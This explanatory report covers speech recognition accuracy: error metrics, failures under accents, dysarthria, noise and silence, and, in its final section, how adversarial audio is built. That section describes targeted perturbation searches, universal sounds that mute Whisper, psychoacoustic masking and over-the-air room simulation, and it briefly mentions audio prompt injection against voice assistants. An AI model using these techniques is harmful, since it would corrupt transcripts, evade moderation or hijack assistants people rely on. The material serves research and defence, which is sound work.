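# Adversarial robustness of speech recognition and the errors that different uses can tolerate

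## How does speech recognition work, and how are its errors counted?

In automatic speech recognition, a computer converts speech into written words. It produces captions for films and meetings, turns dictation into letters and medical notes, and lets people operate phones and cars by voice. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe the task as mapping a waveform to a string of words. They consider the technology good enough for many practical jobs, but the task of recognizing any speaker in any environment far from solved.

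Speech recognisers make mistakes when the sound changes in ordinary ways, such as when a lorry passes behind the speaker, and when someone has designed a recording to mislead them. How much a mistake matters depends on how the text is used. A viewer can ignore a wrong word in a caption, but a nurse may act on the same wrong word in a drug order. The same recogniser can therefore be good enough for one use and unacceptable for another. The rest of this report examines why this happens and how to tell in advance.

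### From sound to features

A microphone converts air pressure into a voltage, and a computer stores that voltage as a series of numbers called samples. OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, described in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), uses 16,000 samples per second. The instruction "give the patient fifteen milligrams now" takes perhaps two and a half seconds to say, so Whisper receives it as about 40,000 numbers. A single sample contains almost no information about which word the speaker is saying.

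To summarise the audio, Whisper's software first cuts the signal into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds, starting a new window every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy of each window in 80 frequency bands. The bands are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, a spacing called the mel scale, which roughly matches how finely the human ear separates tones. The software then takes the logarithm of each energy. The resulting numbers are the features, and they form a grid called the log-mel spectrogram, with 80 rows and 100 columns for each second of sound.

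Other recognisers have no such fixed recipe. In wav2vec 2.0 (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), the network's first layers take the raw waveform and learn during training which patterns to extract. They produce one list of numbers about every 20 milliseconds, each computed from 25 milliseconds of sound.

Both systems then pass the features through an encoder, a neural network that relates every slice of sound to the slices around it. The main designs differ in what comes after the encoder.

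### Three designs

The first design labels each slice of sound. The word "fifteen" may last half a second, which makes about 25 slices for seven letters, and nobody has marked which slice belongs to which letter. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) works without this marking. *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) explains the method step by step. For every slice, the network outputs a probability for each letter and for one extra label, the blank. A fixed rule then turns a row of labels into text by merging adjacent repeated labels and then deleting the blanks. If a dash stands for the blank, the row "ff-i-f-tt-ee-e-n" becomes "fifteen". Without the blank between the two groups of e, they would merge and the result would be "fiften".

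Many different rows collapse to the same text, so CTC adds up their probabilities:

p(Y | X) = Σ_A Π_t p_t(a_t | X)

X is the sound, Y is a candidate text, and A runs over all rows of labels a_1, a_2, … that collapse to Y. The product runs over the slices t. With 100 slices, a text of 50 letters without repeats has almost 10^40 such rows. The sum is still quick to compute, because the algorithm merges partial rows that have reached the same point in the text. Training adjusts the network to raise p(Y | X) for the correct transcript.

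The product means that, once the sound is given, the label for one slice has no influence on the label for another. Hannun's example is a speaker who says "triple A", which a transcriber might write as "triple A" or as "AAA". If the first letter is A, the next should almost certainly be another A, but CTC cannot represent that dependence. Engineers often compensate with a separate language model, which scores candidate texts by how common their word sequences are. This generally helps, but it could also lead the system to choose "fifty milligrams" over "fifteen milligrams" because the phrase is more common, even where "fifteen" matches the sound slightly better.

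Whisper belongs to a second family, the sequence-to-sequence models, which generate text piece by piece. A second network, the decoder, produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) gives the step as

p_i = P(y_i | y_<i, h, c)

where y_i is the next token, y_<i stands for the tokens already written, h is the encoded sound, and c is a short prompt that sets things such as the language and the task. The decoder is in effect a language model with access to a recording, and Radford and colleagues call it an "audio-conditional language model". OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio that came with transcripts on the internet.

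Such a model can use context to settle an unclear sound much better than a bare CTC model can. But it can also produce fluent text with little or no basis in the recording. During development, Radford and colleagues noticed that Whisper tended to output plausible but nearly always wrong names for speakers, because many online transcripts include the speaker's name. They removed this tendency by training the model further on transcripts without such names. As de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) explain in *Too Good to Be True*, Whisper can still output words that nobody said, which researchers call hallucinations.

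The two families overlap. Transducer models combine an encoder that processes the sound in order with a component that uses the text produced so far. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) pairs the same kind of wav2vec 2.0 encoder with either a single CTC output layer or a decoder like those in language models, so the two designs can differ only in the last stage.

Audio-language models, the third design, need not produce a transcript. In early voice assistants, a recogniser turned speech into text, a language model answered in text, and a synthesiser read the answer aloud. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the move to systems that feed sound straight into the language model. Some convert the sound into discrete audio tokens, which sit beside the word tokens. Others project the acoustic features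 into the numerical space the model uses for words, and a few do both. The output is an answer or an action, so a user may have no written record of the words the model based it on. Speech can also be material to analyse or an instruction to follow, sometimes both in one recording, and an attacker can exploit that ambiguity.

### Word error rate

For systems that do write a transcript, the usual measure is the word error rate (WER). An evaluator takes a reference transcript, normally one that a person has made, and finds the smallest number of edits that separates it from the recogniser's output:

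WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words (in the reference but missing from the output), I the number of inserted words (in the output but not in the reference), and N the number of words in the reference. If the reference is accurate, N is also the number of words the speaker said.

Suppose a speaker says "Give the patient fifteen milligrams now", which has six words. If one recogniser outputs "give the patient fifty milligrams now" and another outputs "give a patient fifteen milligrams now", each has made one substitution, so each has a WER of 1/6, or about 17 per cent. The first error more than triples the dose if nobody catches it. The second has no effect, because a nurse at the bedside knows which patient is meant.

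WER can exceed 100 per cent, because insertions have no upper limit while N stays fixed. If a recogniser gets all six words right and then repeats "now" seven more times, WER is 7/6. WER also counts differences in spelling and layout as errors. Output that reads "15 mg" where the reference has "fifteen milligrams" counts as two substitutions, although the meaning is the same. Evaluators therefore normalise both texts first, for example by removing punctuation and writing numbers out as words. Radford and colleagues built an extensive normaliser, but warn that they may have fitted it too closely to Whisper's style. Two published figures are comparable only if both were calculated with the same normalisation.

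Normalisation doesn't fix the larger problem that WER gives every word the same weight. A WER of 5 per cent on 10,000 words means 500 edits, whether they all fall on articles or all on doses. WER can therefore rank a worse transcript above a better one. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *SMART* with the sentence "There are no new memories added; you have not changed the story." One recogniser dropped "not", which reversed the meaning but gave a WER of only 1/12. Another kept every word but added "uh, well" at the start, for a higher WER of 2/12.

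### Critical errors

Several groups have proposed counting errors by their consequences. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) defines a meaning-critical error as a failure to preserve what the speaker meant, and reports the share of utterances that contain one. Gu and colleagues keep the denominator of WER but count only the edits in stretches of text where errors damage the meaning. By their method, transcribing "fifteen" as "fifty" would still score 1/6, and transcribing "the" as "a" would presumably score zero.

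In a hospital or a control tower, the errors that matter are critical errors, which change what someone does next, such as a wrong drug, dose or runway. An error can change the meaning of a sentence without being critical. Dropping "not" from a recorded lecture reverses a sentence, but probably nobody acts on it. Writing "fifty" for "fifteen" is critical in a drug order but harmless in the subtitles of a hospital drama. So we can't list a recogniser's critical errors from its transcripts alone. We first need to know who will read the text and what they will do with it.

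WER remains in use despite criticism because it can be computed from a reference transcript with a fixed procedure. Counting critical errors requires a human or machine to judge which errors are critical, and judges disagree. In *A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics and Identifying Critical Errors*, Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which readers find a faulty transcript acceptable. They know of no evidence that this point is universal, since it may vary with the context and the reader.

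### Scores and thresholds

Many speech systems must also make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether someone said the phrase that wakes the device or whether a caller owns the account. A system that sorts inputs into such categories is a classifier. It computes a score for each input, and its operator sets an operating threshold, the score above which the system accepts the input or acts on it.

In an invented example, a bank receives ten calls. Five come from the account's owner and score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. The other five come from strangers and score 0.65, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

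| Operating threshold | Owner's calls rejected | Strangers' calls accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.55 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.67 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Because the two groups overlap, no threshold eliminates both false acceptances and false rejections. Moving the threshold reduces one but increases the other, so the best setting depends on how much harm each does. A better classifier could reduce both by separating the groups more clearly.

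If a recogniser transcribing a dose gives "fifteen" a probability of 0.52 and "fifty" 0.45, the software can write down "fifteen" or ask the speaker to repeat the dose. Asking again, or referring the case to a person, is called the reject option. It doesn't catch errors where the recogniser assigns a high probability to the wrong word.

### Errors that someone wants

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output or one the attacker chose. The attacker adds a change, called the perturbation δ, to the original recording x, so the model receives x + δ. The attacker looks for a δ that changes the output, and often also requires that a human listener notice little or nothing. An attacker may accept any wrong transcript or want a particular sentence, which is normally harder to achieve.

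Whether an attack is realistic depends on the attacker's knowledge and access, so security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In the threat model of Chen and colleagues, for example, the attacker wants to make a voice assistant misbehave without alerting its user. The attacker knows the architecture and parameters of the assistant's model and can tamper with a recording that the user will submit, but cannot see or change what the user asks about the recording.

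In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can use them to calculate how a small change to each audio sample would change the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the parameters and must use other methods, such as submitting recordings and studying the results.

A speech recognizer can thus transcribe "fifteen" as "fifty" for three reasons, and the usefulness of a measured error rate depends on which one applies. One is chance. The speaker, room and microphone all resemble those in the test recordings, but the end of the word happens to be indistinct. In this case, a WER from a fair test reasonably predicts how often words will be wrong, though not which words.

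Another is a shift in conditions, where the recogniser receives speech unlike the speech it was trained on, such as a different accent, a noisier room, or conversation instead of reading aloud. Radford and colleagues note that developers usually test a model on the same kind of data it was trained on, while a human transcriber often gets no such preparation, so a test that appears to compare the two measures different abilities. After a shift, the earlier error figure no longer applies, but an evaluator can collect recordings from the new setting and measure again, because nobody there is trying to make the recogniser fail.

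A low error rate does not assure reliability against an attacker. The rate is an average over recordings that nobody chose for their effect on the recogniser, and an attacker can choose recordings that make it fail. Suppose that a recogniser fails on only one in a million of the recordings an attacker could make. That would be excellent for ordinary users, but an attacker who can find one such recording and replay it under the same conditions has an attack that works every time.

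## Which ordinary changes in sound cause errors?

The best recognisers now make five or six errors per hundred words on public tests of English. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems. In its results of 27 March 2026, Cohere Labs Transcribe had the lowest average word error rate on clips of up to 30 seconds, 5.42 per cent, and Whisper large-v3 had 7.44 per cent. Error rates were higher on longer recordings, where ElevenLabs Scribe v2 had the lowest average, 7.32 per cent, and Whisper large-v3 had 11.2 per cent. These test sets include meetings and earnings calls. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) reports rates between 1.5 and 3.5 per cent for nine models on LibriSpeech test-clean, a set of audiobook readings.

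Low error rates on public test sets deserve some suspicion, because developers can tune a model to those sets. Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) report in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* that leading recognisers already show signs of such tuning. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) checks for it by blanking out a spoken number in a test recording and seeing whether the recogniser writes the number anyway.

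### Accent and dialect

In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial recognisers, from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). The gap was just as large on identical phrases, so the team traced it to how the systems modelled sound rather than to word choice or grammar. Grammar may still add errors, since later work cited in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) links some of them to features of African American English such as the habitual "be".

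Ginjala and colleagues repeated the comparison on newer models with Fair-Speech, a set of about 26,000 recordings in which Americans read the same prompts. Black speakers had the highest WER in all nine models. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which uses a pretrained language model as its decoder, had a WER of 8.45 per cent for Black speakers and 2.79 per cent for white speakers. Whisper large-v3 had 10.25 and 9.42 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

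Error rates are therefore much lower than in 2020, although some of the fall must come from the use of read prompts, which are usually easier than interviews. The ratio between the groups' error rates has risen from 1.8 in 2020 to 3.0 for Qwen, but the difference has fallen from 16 percentage points to under 6. A Black speaker would still get fewer errors from Qwen than from Whisper, whose error rates are more equal.

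Errors remain frequent for some other accents. In *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), Whisper Large and Conformer Large had a WER of about 38 per cent, compared with published figures of 2 to 3 per cent on LibriSpeech test-clean. The two test sets also differ in text and recording conditions, so accent may not explain the whole difference.

The effect of an accent on error rates also varies. In *PAREDA* (2026), a set of research discussions, OpenAI's hosted Whisper made more errors on Australian samples (about 18 per cent) than on Indian ones (10 per cent). Playing the speech 1.5 times faster raised these figures to 26 and 15 per cent.

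The way software feeds sound to a model can also increase errors more for some accents than for others. Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Accent Gap*, collected spoken banking queries from 90 people for the British bank NatWest. When Qwen3-ASR-1.7B received each query whole, its WER for Scottish speakers was 11.4 per cent, averaged over clean and degraded versions of the recordings. When it received the sound in one-second pieces, as a live assistant might supply it, its WER rose to 22.2 per cent. The increase for the other accent groups was less than 3 percentage points.

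Accent also affects models that answer speech directly. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) found that OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 6.2 per cent of spoken comprehension questions incorrectly for General American voices and 11.9 per cent for Mandarin-accented ones.

### Disordered speech

Dysarthria is a motor speech disorder that can result from cerebral palsy, a stroke or Parkinson's disease. For *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2025) sent recordings of eight people with dysarthria to eight commercial services in September 2025. Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 1.6 per cent for the two speakers with mild dysarthria, 17.7 per cent for the two with moderate dysarthria and 52.9 per cent for the four with severe dysarthria. No service got below 51 per cent for the severe group.

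These figures come from too few speakers to predict another person's error rate. Within the severe group alone, speakers' average error rates across all services ranged from 49.3 to 77.5 per cent. The test was also lenient in some ways, since the speakers wore headset microphones and Alsayegh and Masood capped each utterance's WER at 100 per cent. Still, these errors are a problem for people whose condition also limits their hands, because voice control may be the only way they can operate a device.

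Under default settings, language models did no better than conventional recognisers on severe dysarthria, even though they might be able to guess unclear words from context. GPT-4o sometimes switched to other languages. Instructing it to transcribe the English verbatim lowered its WER from 60.1 to 52.9 per cent, about the same as Whisper's.

### Noise, distance and other voices

Engineers describe noise by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels. At 0 dB the speech and the noise have equal energy, and at 10 dB the speech has ten times as much. Distance between the speaker and the microphone lowers the ratio and adds echo, which makes each sound overlap the next.

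To separate these effects from the choice of words, Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026), in *FFASR*, recorded 15 people reading sentences in an echo-free chamber. They then simulated how the voices would sound in 14 rooms, on average about four metres from the microphone. Haq and colleagues degraded their banking queries in a similar way.

| Evaluation | Condition | Average WER |
|---|---|---|
| Saini and colleagues, 15 leading systems | Close to the microphone, no echo | 4.4% |
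| | In a room, SNR of 14 dB or more | 10.1% |
| | In a room, SNR of 8 to 12 dB | 20.5% |
| | In a room, SNR of −2 to 6 dB | 41.3% |
| Haq and colleagues, banking queries | Clean | 6.0% |
| | Echo | 9.8% |
| | Noise | 11.8% |
| | Telephone line | 12.9% |
| | Other people talking | 20.0% |
| | Several distortions combined | 28.6% |

When people spoke close to the microphone, all 15 systems in the first evaluation had error rates between 3.8 and 5.4 per cent. In the noisiest rooms the rates ranged from 28.4 to 57.0 per cent, so a buyer who compared the systems only on clean speech would have had almost no warning of the difference. Moving while speaking added another 1 to 3 percentage points.

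The rooms are simulated, and most of the team, including the lead author, work for Treble Technologies, which sells room-simulation software. They compared simulated with measured acoustics in one office, and the WERs differed by 1.7 points on average. That supports the simulation for that office, but the difference could be larger in other rooms.

Noise seems to cause fewer errors when the speaker is close to the microphone. When Ginjala and colleagues added noise at 0 dB to Fair-Speech, the WER of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B rose only from 4.7 to 7.4 per cent and that of Whisper large-v3 from 7.8 to 12.1 per cent. Strong echo alone raised Qwen's WER to 5.0 per cent. The speakers, models and noises differ from those in *FFASR*, so the comparison is loose, but it and the last row of the table both suggest that noise and echo together cause more errors than either does alone.

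In the tests of Haq and colleagues, competing voices caused more errors than noise did, even though the voices were always at least 5 dB fainter than the speaker and the noise was sometimes louder than the speaker. This is presumably because the voices also contain words that a recogniser can transcribe. *Omnilingual-MsASR* (2026) reports error rates of about 23 to 44 per cent for Google's Gemini models on long videos with several speakers, though these rates also count correct words that the transcript assigns to the wrong person.

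### Silence and invented text

A recording without speech should produce an empty transcript, but in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Whisper produced text in 40.3 per cent of 301,317 runs on such audio. Much of this text consisted of stock phrases, and two thirds of the hallucinations were texts that appeared more than once.

Silence and noise can make a sequence-to-sequence model write words that nobody said, because it predicts each word from its own earlier words as well as from the sound. Clear speech makes one continuation far more probable than the others, but silence or noise favours none of them, so the choice depends mainly on which words usually follow the text so far. Whisper's training data probably make this worse. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin,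 Popov and colleagues, 2026) points out that recordings from the internet can pair silence or music with unrelated text, which teaches the model to write something where nobody speaks.

Unclear speech can set off the same process. Ginjala and colleagues report that when an Indian-accented speaker read "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", Whisper large-v3 transcribed it as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens", which sounds a little similar and is much more common. The model can also repeat a phrase over and over, because each repetition makes another more likely. In the noisiest rooms of *FFASR*, the two smallest Whisper models output so many words that nobody had said that their WERs reached 117 and 137 per cent.

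A CTC model without a language model labels each slice of audio independently, which prevents it from continuing to produce text in this way but also from using context to fill a gap. When Ginjala and colleagues blanked out 30 per cent of each Fair-Speech recording, wav2vec 2.0 had a WER of 58.9 per cent, compared with 36.8 per cent for Whisper large-v3 and 33.9 per cent for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B.

A speech recognizer with a stronger language model does not necessarily insert more words that nobody said. On Indian-accented speech, Whisper large-v3 inserted 9.6 words per hundred, while all five models that use pretrained language models as decoders inserted fewer than 3.1. Ginjala and colleagues attribute much of the variation to the encoder, especially how much it compresses the sound. When they added silence to recordings, Qwen3-ASR's errors barely changed, but Whisper made more errors as the silence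 got longer. With a pause a quarter as long as the utterance, Whisper-small's word error rate rose to 4.2 times its value without the added silence for African-accented speakers, but hardly changed for Canadians.

The best-known estimate of how often Whisper invents content in everyday transcription comes from a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that the study found invented content in about 1 per cent of transcripts, more often where the recording had long pauses. Roughly 38 per cent of the inventions were potentially harmful or misleading, or about four transcripts in a thousand. The newer, much higher rates come from audio without speech or with heavy damage, so they are evidence that the rate depends heavily on how much of a recording is speech, not that Whisper has become worse.

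### What an average conceals

Suppose 1,000 people each dictate 100 words, and the recogniser has an overall WER of 5 per cent, or 5,000 errors in 100,000 words. If 100 of these people have an accent for which the WER is 20 per cent, they account for 2,000 of the errors. The other 900 people have 3,000 errors in 90,000 words, a WER of 3.3 per cent. The overall WER therefore does not show that one tenth of the users get 40 per cent of the errors, at six times the rate of everyone else.

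The overall WER can even improve because badly served users stop using the product. If half of them stop, 4,000 errors remain in 95,000 words and the WER falls to 4.2 per cent, although nobody's transcripts have become more accurate.

Real evaluations show the same pattern, though less starkly. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) covers fourteen English accents, and even models with a good average had a large gap between their best and worst accents. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) reports that overall WER also often hides much worse results on speech full of names and specialist terms. In the banking queries of Haq and colleagues, recognisers got the name of one common retailer right in only 56.3 per cent of cases. They also tended to turn "60" into "sixteen" or "six", after which the assistant added up a customer's spending over the wrong number of days and gave the result without warning.

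### Why confidence can stay high

Software that asks the speaker to repeat whenever a recogniser's confidence score is low can still miss errors, because the score usually comes from the probabilities of the tokens, and in a model that generates text these partly measure how predictable the text is. For example, Whisper might receive only the hum of a fan and begin to write "thank you for watching". It might give the first word a probability of just 0.30, but the other three about 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99, because they are easy to predict once the first is written. The average of the four natural logarithms is −0.32. By default Whisper discards a passage only if this average is below −1 and the model also gives a probability above 0.6 that nobody is speaking, so it would keep the invented sentence whatever the second probability was.

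Aparin and colleagues measured how often this filter fails. Whisper large-v3 let through 87 per cent of nearly 27,000 clips from collections of non-speech sound, although its WER on LibriSpeech test-clean was only 2.11 per cent. One collection included some clips containing human voices or music, but with these removed, the model still let through 73.6 per cent of that collection, compared with 75.0 per cent before.

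Confidence is also a weak guide to errors in real conversation. Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*, tested a streaming recogniser from NVIDIA on distant-microphone recordings of meetings and dinner parties. They flagged tokens by entropy, a measure of how widely the recogniser spreads its probability over the alternatives, and set the threshold so that 70 per cent of the flags were correct. The flags caught between 4 and 18.5 per cent of the wrong tokens, depending on the data set. A detector they trained to find errors caught 32 to 49 per cent on three of the four data sets but only 10 per cent on the fourth. A system that asked speakers to repeat whatever it flagged would therefore still miss most of the errors.

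## How are recordings made that deceive a speech recogniser?

Most published attacks reuse the algorithm that trains recognisers. During training, software measures how far the recogniser's output is from the correct transcript and adjusts the network's parameters to bring the output closer. An attacker who has the parameters can keep them fixed and adjust the recording instead, until the recogniser outputs the attacker's text. This takes only minor changes to the algorithm, as Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*.

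### The search for a perturbation

The best earlier attack that altered an existing recording could only make a recogniser write phrases that sounded like what the speaker had said. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, removed this limit with a white-box attack on DeepSpeech, an open-source CTC recogniser. Their method looks for the perturbation δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · L(x + δ, t), subject to dB_x(δ) ≤ τ

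Here x is the original recording, such as "Give the patient fifteen milligrams now", and t is the text the attacker wants, such as the same sentence with "fifty". ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared changes to the samples, which is small if the perturbation is quiet. The loss L is −log p(t | x + δ), where p is the probability that CTC assigns to a text. It is near zero when the recogniser is almost certain of t and grows as t becomes less probable. The constant c sets the weight of the loss relative to ‖δ‖². dB_x(δ) is the peak level of the perturbation relative to that of the recording, in decibels, and τ is the highest level allowed. Whenever the search succeeds, the software lowers τ and searches again, until it can find no quieter solution.

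Trying perturbations at random would be hopeless, because even this short sentence has about 40,000 samples. The gradient makes the search practical. It gives, for each sample, the rate at which the objective would rise or fall if that sample changed slightly, and the software can compute all 40,000 rates in one backward pass through the network. It then updates the perturbation by

δ ← δ − η ∇J

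where J is the objective, ∇J its gradient with respect to δ, and η the size of the step. Every sample moves a little in the direction that lowers the objective. The software then computes a new gradient and repeats the step.

A rough calculation shows why the changes can be so small. Suppose that moving any one sample by one unit changes the loss by g. If the attacker moves all 40,000 samples by one unit, each in the direction that lowers the loss, the loss falls by 40,000g. Random noise of the same size raises the loss at some samples and lowers it at others, so it typically changes the loss by only about √40,000 times g, or 200g. The designed noise therefore has about 200 times the effect at the same loudness. In a real network, g differs between samples and changes as the recording changes, so this figure is only an illustration.

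Because the rates change, one large step was not enough to produce a chosen sentence. Carlini and Wagner found that the loss fell at first but soon levelled off. They took many small steps instead, which required about an hour of computing per recording. They chose ten wrong sentences for each of 100 recordings and got DeepSpeech to write all 1,000 exactly. The perturbations averaged −31 dB relative to the speech, so their peaks were about one thirty-fifth as high. The loudest reached about −15 dB, or roughly a sixth as high.

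Each additional character in the target sentence required a perturbation about 0.1 dB louder. Making DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as sentences took a louder perturbation, −20 dB on average. Suppressing speech appeared to be easier, since a perturbation below −45 dB was enough to make DeepSpeech transcribe nothing.

### Targeted, untargeted and universal attacks

These attacks are targeted, since the attacker chooses the text. An untargeted attack only raises the loss of the correct text, and even a single gradient step can produce errors. Carlini and Wagner considered the result usually uninteresting, because turning "sentence" into "sentense" does little for an attacker. But stronger untargeted attacks can make a transcript useless, which may be enough for someone trying to keep speech from being transcribed.

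An attacker who computes a perturbation for one particular recording must have that recording in advance. A universal perturbation also works on speech the attacker has never heard. To find one, the software adds up the loss over many example recordings x_1, x_2, … and looks for a single δ that lowers the total:

minimise Σ_j L(δ ⊕ x_j, t)

The symbol ⊕ here means that the sound δ comes first and the recording follows it.

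In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a short sound for each of eight Whisper models that stops the model from transcribing the speech that follows. Whisper stops transcribing when it produces an end-of-text token, so they searched for a sound that makes it produce this token first. The sounds last 0.64 seconds and probably resemble static. When the sounds were placed before LibriSpeech recordings not used in the search, every model produced an empty transcript for more than 97 per cent of the recordings. A random sound of the same length had no effect. The attack failed mostly on long recordings, and even then the transcripts lost at least half their words on average.

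The sounds also made the models produce no transcript for more than 90 per cent of recordings from other collections, including TED talks and BBC broadcasts. They worked less reliably when Raina and colleagues instructed Whisper to translate French into English rather than transcribe. The smallest model still produced nothing for 99.9 per cent of recordings, but the medium-sized one produced nothing for only 10.5 per cent. Someone could use such a sound to get hate speech past automatic moderation, or to stop others from transcribing a private conversation.

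Live speech is harder to attack than a file, because the attacker has to prepare noise for words that the speaker has not yet said. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to predict the next words from the first seconds of speech. A trained network then turns the prediction and the sound so far into noise for the following three seconds. The noise had a hundredth of the energy of the speech it covered. It raised the word error rate of wav2vec 2.0 from 2 to 35.6 per cent, while white noise of the same energy changed it by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

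The figure of 35.6 per cent applies only if the noise starts the instant the attacker stops listening, but the software needed about 0.6 seconds to compute the noise. With delays of half a second or a second, WER was between 11 and 21 per cent. It is also unclear why the predictions help. When Xie and colleagues replaced the predicted words with a transcript of the words that followed, the best result fell from 35.6 to 23.5 per cent, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from predicting correctly.

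### Hiding the perturbation under other sounds

The volume of a perturbation is a poor guide to whether people will notice it. A faint hiss is easy to hear in a pause, but a louder one can be inaudible during a strong vowel. A loud sound raises the volume at which other sounds at nearby frequencies become audible. MP3 compression uses this effect, called masking, to discard sounds that listeners would not hear.

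Schönherr and colleagues used the hearing thresholds from MP3 compression to confine the perturbation, as far as possible, to the times and frequencies where the original sound would mask it. They attacked Kaldi, a recogniser that combines a neural network with an older statistical model, and succeeded in up to 98 per cent of cases. Computing the attack took less than two minutes for a ten-second file. None of their test listeners could make out the hidden text, and the perturbation did not make the original speech harder for them to understand.

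Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, made masking a term in the objective:

minimise L(x + δ, t) + α · average over k of max(0, P_δ(k) − θ_x(k))

P_δ(k) is the level of the perturbation in frequency band k, θ_x(k) is the threshold below which the original recording masks the perturbation, and α sets the weight of this term. If the threshold in a band is 40 dB, a perturbation of 38 dB adds nothing to the term and one of 45 dB adds 5. The search can therefore add energy without penalty wherever listeners won't hear it.

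This attack made Lingvo, a sequence-to-sequence recogniser, output the attacker's chosen sentence exactly for all 1,000 recordings. Lingvo transcribed only 58.6 per cent of the unaltered recordings without error. It was more accurate on the attacker's sentences because the attacker keeps adjusting the recording until the transcript is perfect, which an ordinary speaker doesn't do.

Qin and colleagues also asked 80 people, recruited online and wearing headphones, whether recordings contained any background noise. The listeners said yes for 19 per cent of the originals, 23 per cent of the masked attacks and 66 per cent of attacks made by Carlini and Wagner's method. When given an original and its masked version together, they identified the original 66 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Someone who hears a masked recording once therefore has little reason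 to suspect it, but listeners can sometimes detect the change when they compare it with the original.

### Through a loudspeaker and a microphone

All these results come from sound files fed directly into the recogniser. Carlini and Wagner's recordings no longer deceived it when played through a loudspeaker. Over-the-air attacks already existed, including commands shifted into ultrasound, but most synthesised new sound instead of altering a recording.

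Loudspeakers and microphones weaken some frequencies more than others, and the room adds echoes. An echo that travels 3.4 metres further than the direct sound arrives 10 milliseconds later, which is 160 samples at Whisper's sampling rate. Each sample the microphone records therefore mixes sounds that the loudspeaker played at many earlier moments. The recogniser has learnt to handle such changes in speech, but the attacker has fitted the perturbation to one exact series of numbers. Random noise too faint to alter the transcript of ordinary speech was enough to break Carlini and Wagner's attack, and some defences try to exploit this weakness. When Qin and colleagues simulated playback in rooms, the success rate of their masked attack fell from 100 per cent to zero.

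To make a perturbation survive, attackers include the room in the search. If r(x + δ) is the recording as it would sound in room r, the objective becomes the average loss over many simulated rooms:

minimise E_r [L(r(x + δ), t)]

An attacker who builds the perturbation using sufficiently varied simulated rooms doesn't need to know the real room. *Imperio* (2019) reports attacks of this kind that worked through real loudspeakers from metres away, even when the microphone picked up only reflected sound. Perturbations built from simulated rooms were more robust than those built from measurements of real ones. The recogniser was a hybrid of a neural network and an older statistical model.

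Perturbations that still work after playback are usually more noticeable. Qin and colleagues raised the success rate in simulated rooms to 63 per cent, but listeners heard noise in every recording. After they added masking, listeners heard noise in 83 per cent of the recordings, compared with 6 per cent for unaltered speech, and the success rate dropped to 50 per cent. Qin and colleagues did not get these recordings to work fully through a real loudspeaker.

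Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, tried the combination with a portable loudspeaker and a laptop's microphone. His search covered more than 700 simulated rooms at once. It also shifted the recording randomly in time, since an attacker can't control where the recogniser's windows begin. He left out one part at a time to see what each contributed, and played each resulting recording ten times. WER in this table compares the transcript with the attacker's text, so a low figure means a successful attack.

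| Effects simulated during the search | Exact matches in 10 plays | WER against the attacker's text |
|---|---|---|
| Room, timing, loudspeaker and microphone | 4 | 9% |
| Room and timing only | 2 | 20% |
| Room, loudspeaker and microphone only | 1 | 24% |
| Timing, loudspeaker and microphone only | 0 | 87% |

Simulating the room clearly mattered most. The differences among the other three rows could be due to chance, because each figure comes from ten plays of a single recording.

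The attack worked better with masking, although Protopopov had expected masking to weaken it. Without masking, the full simulation produced no exact match in ten plays and a WER of 44 per cent. The improvement may have come from extra searching rather than from masking itself. The software tightened the masking only after the attack had worked in every simulated room, so the masked version went through far more rounds of search and took 11.5 hours instead of one. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

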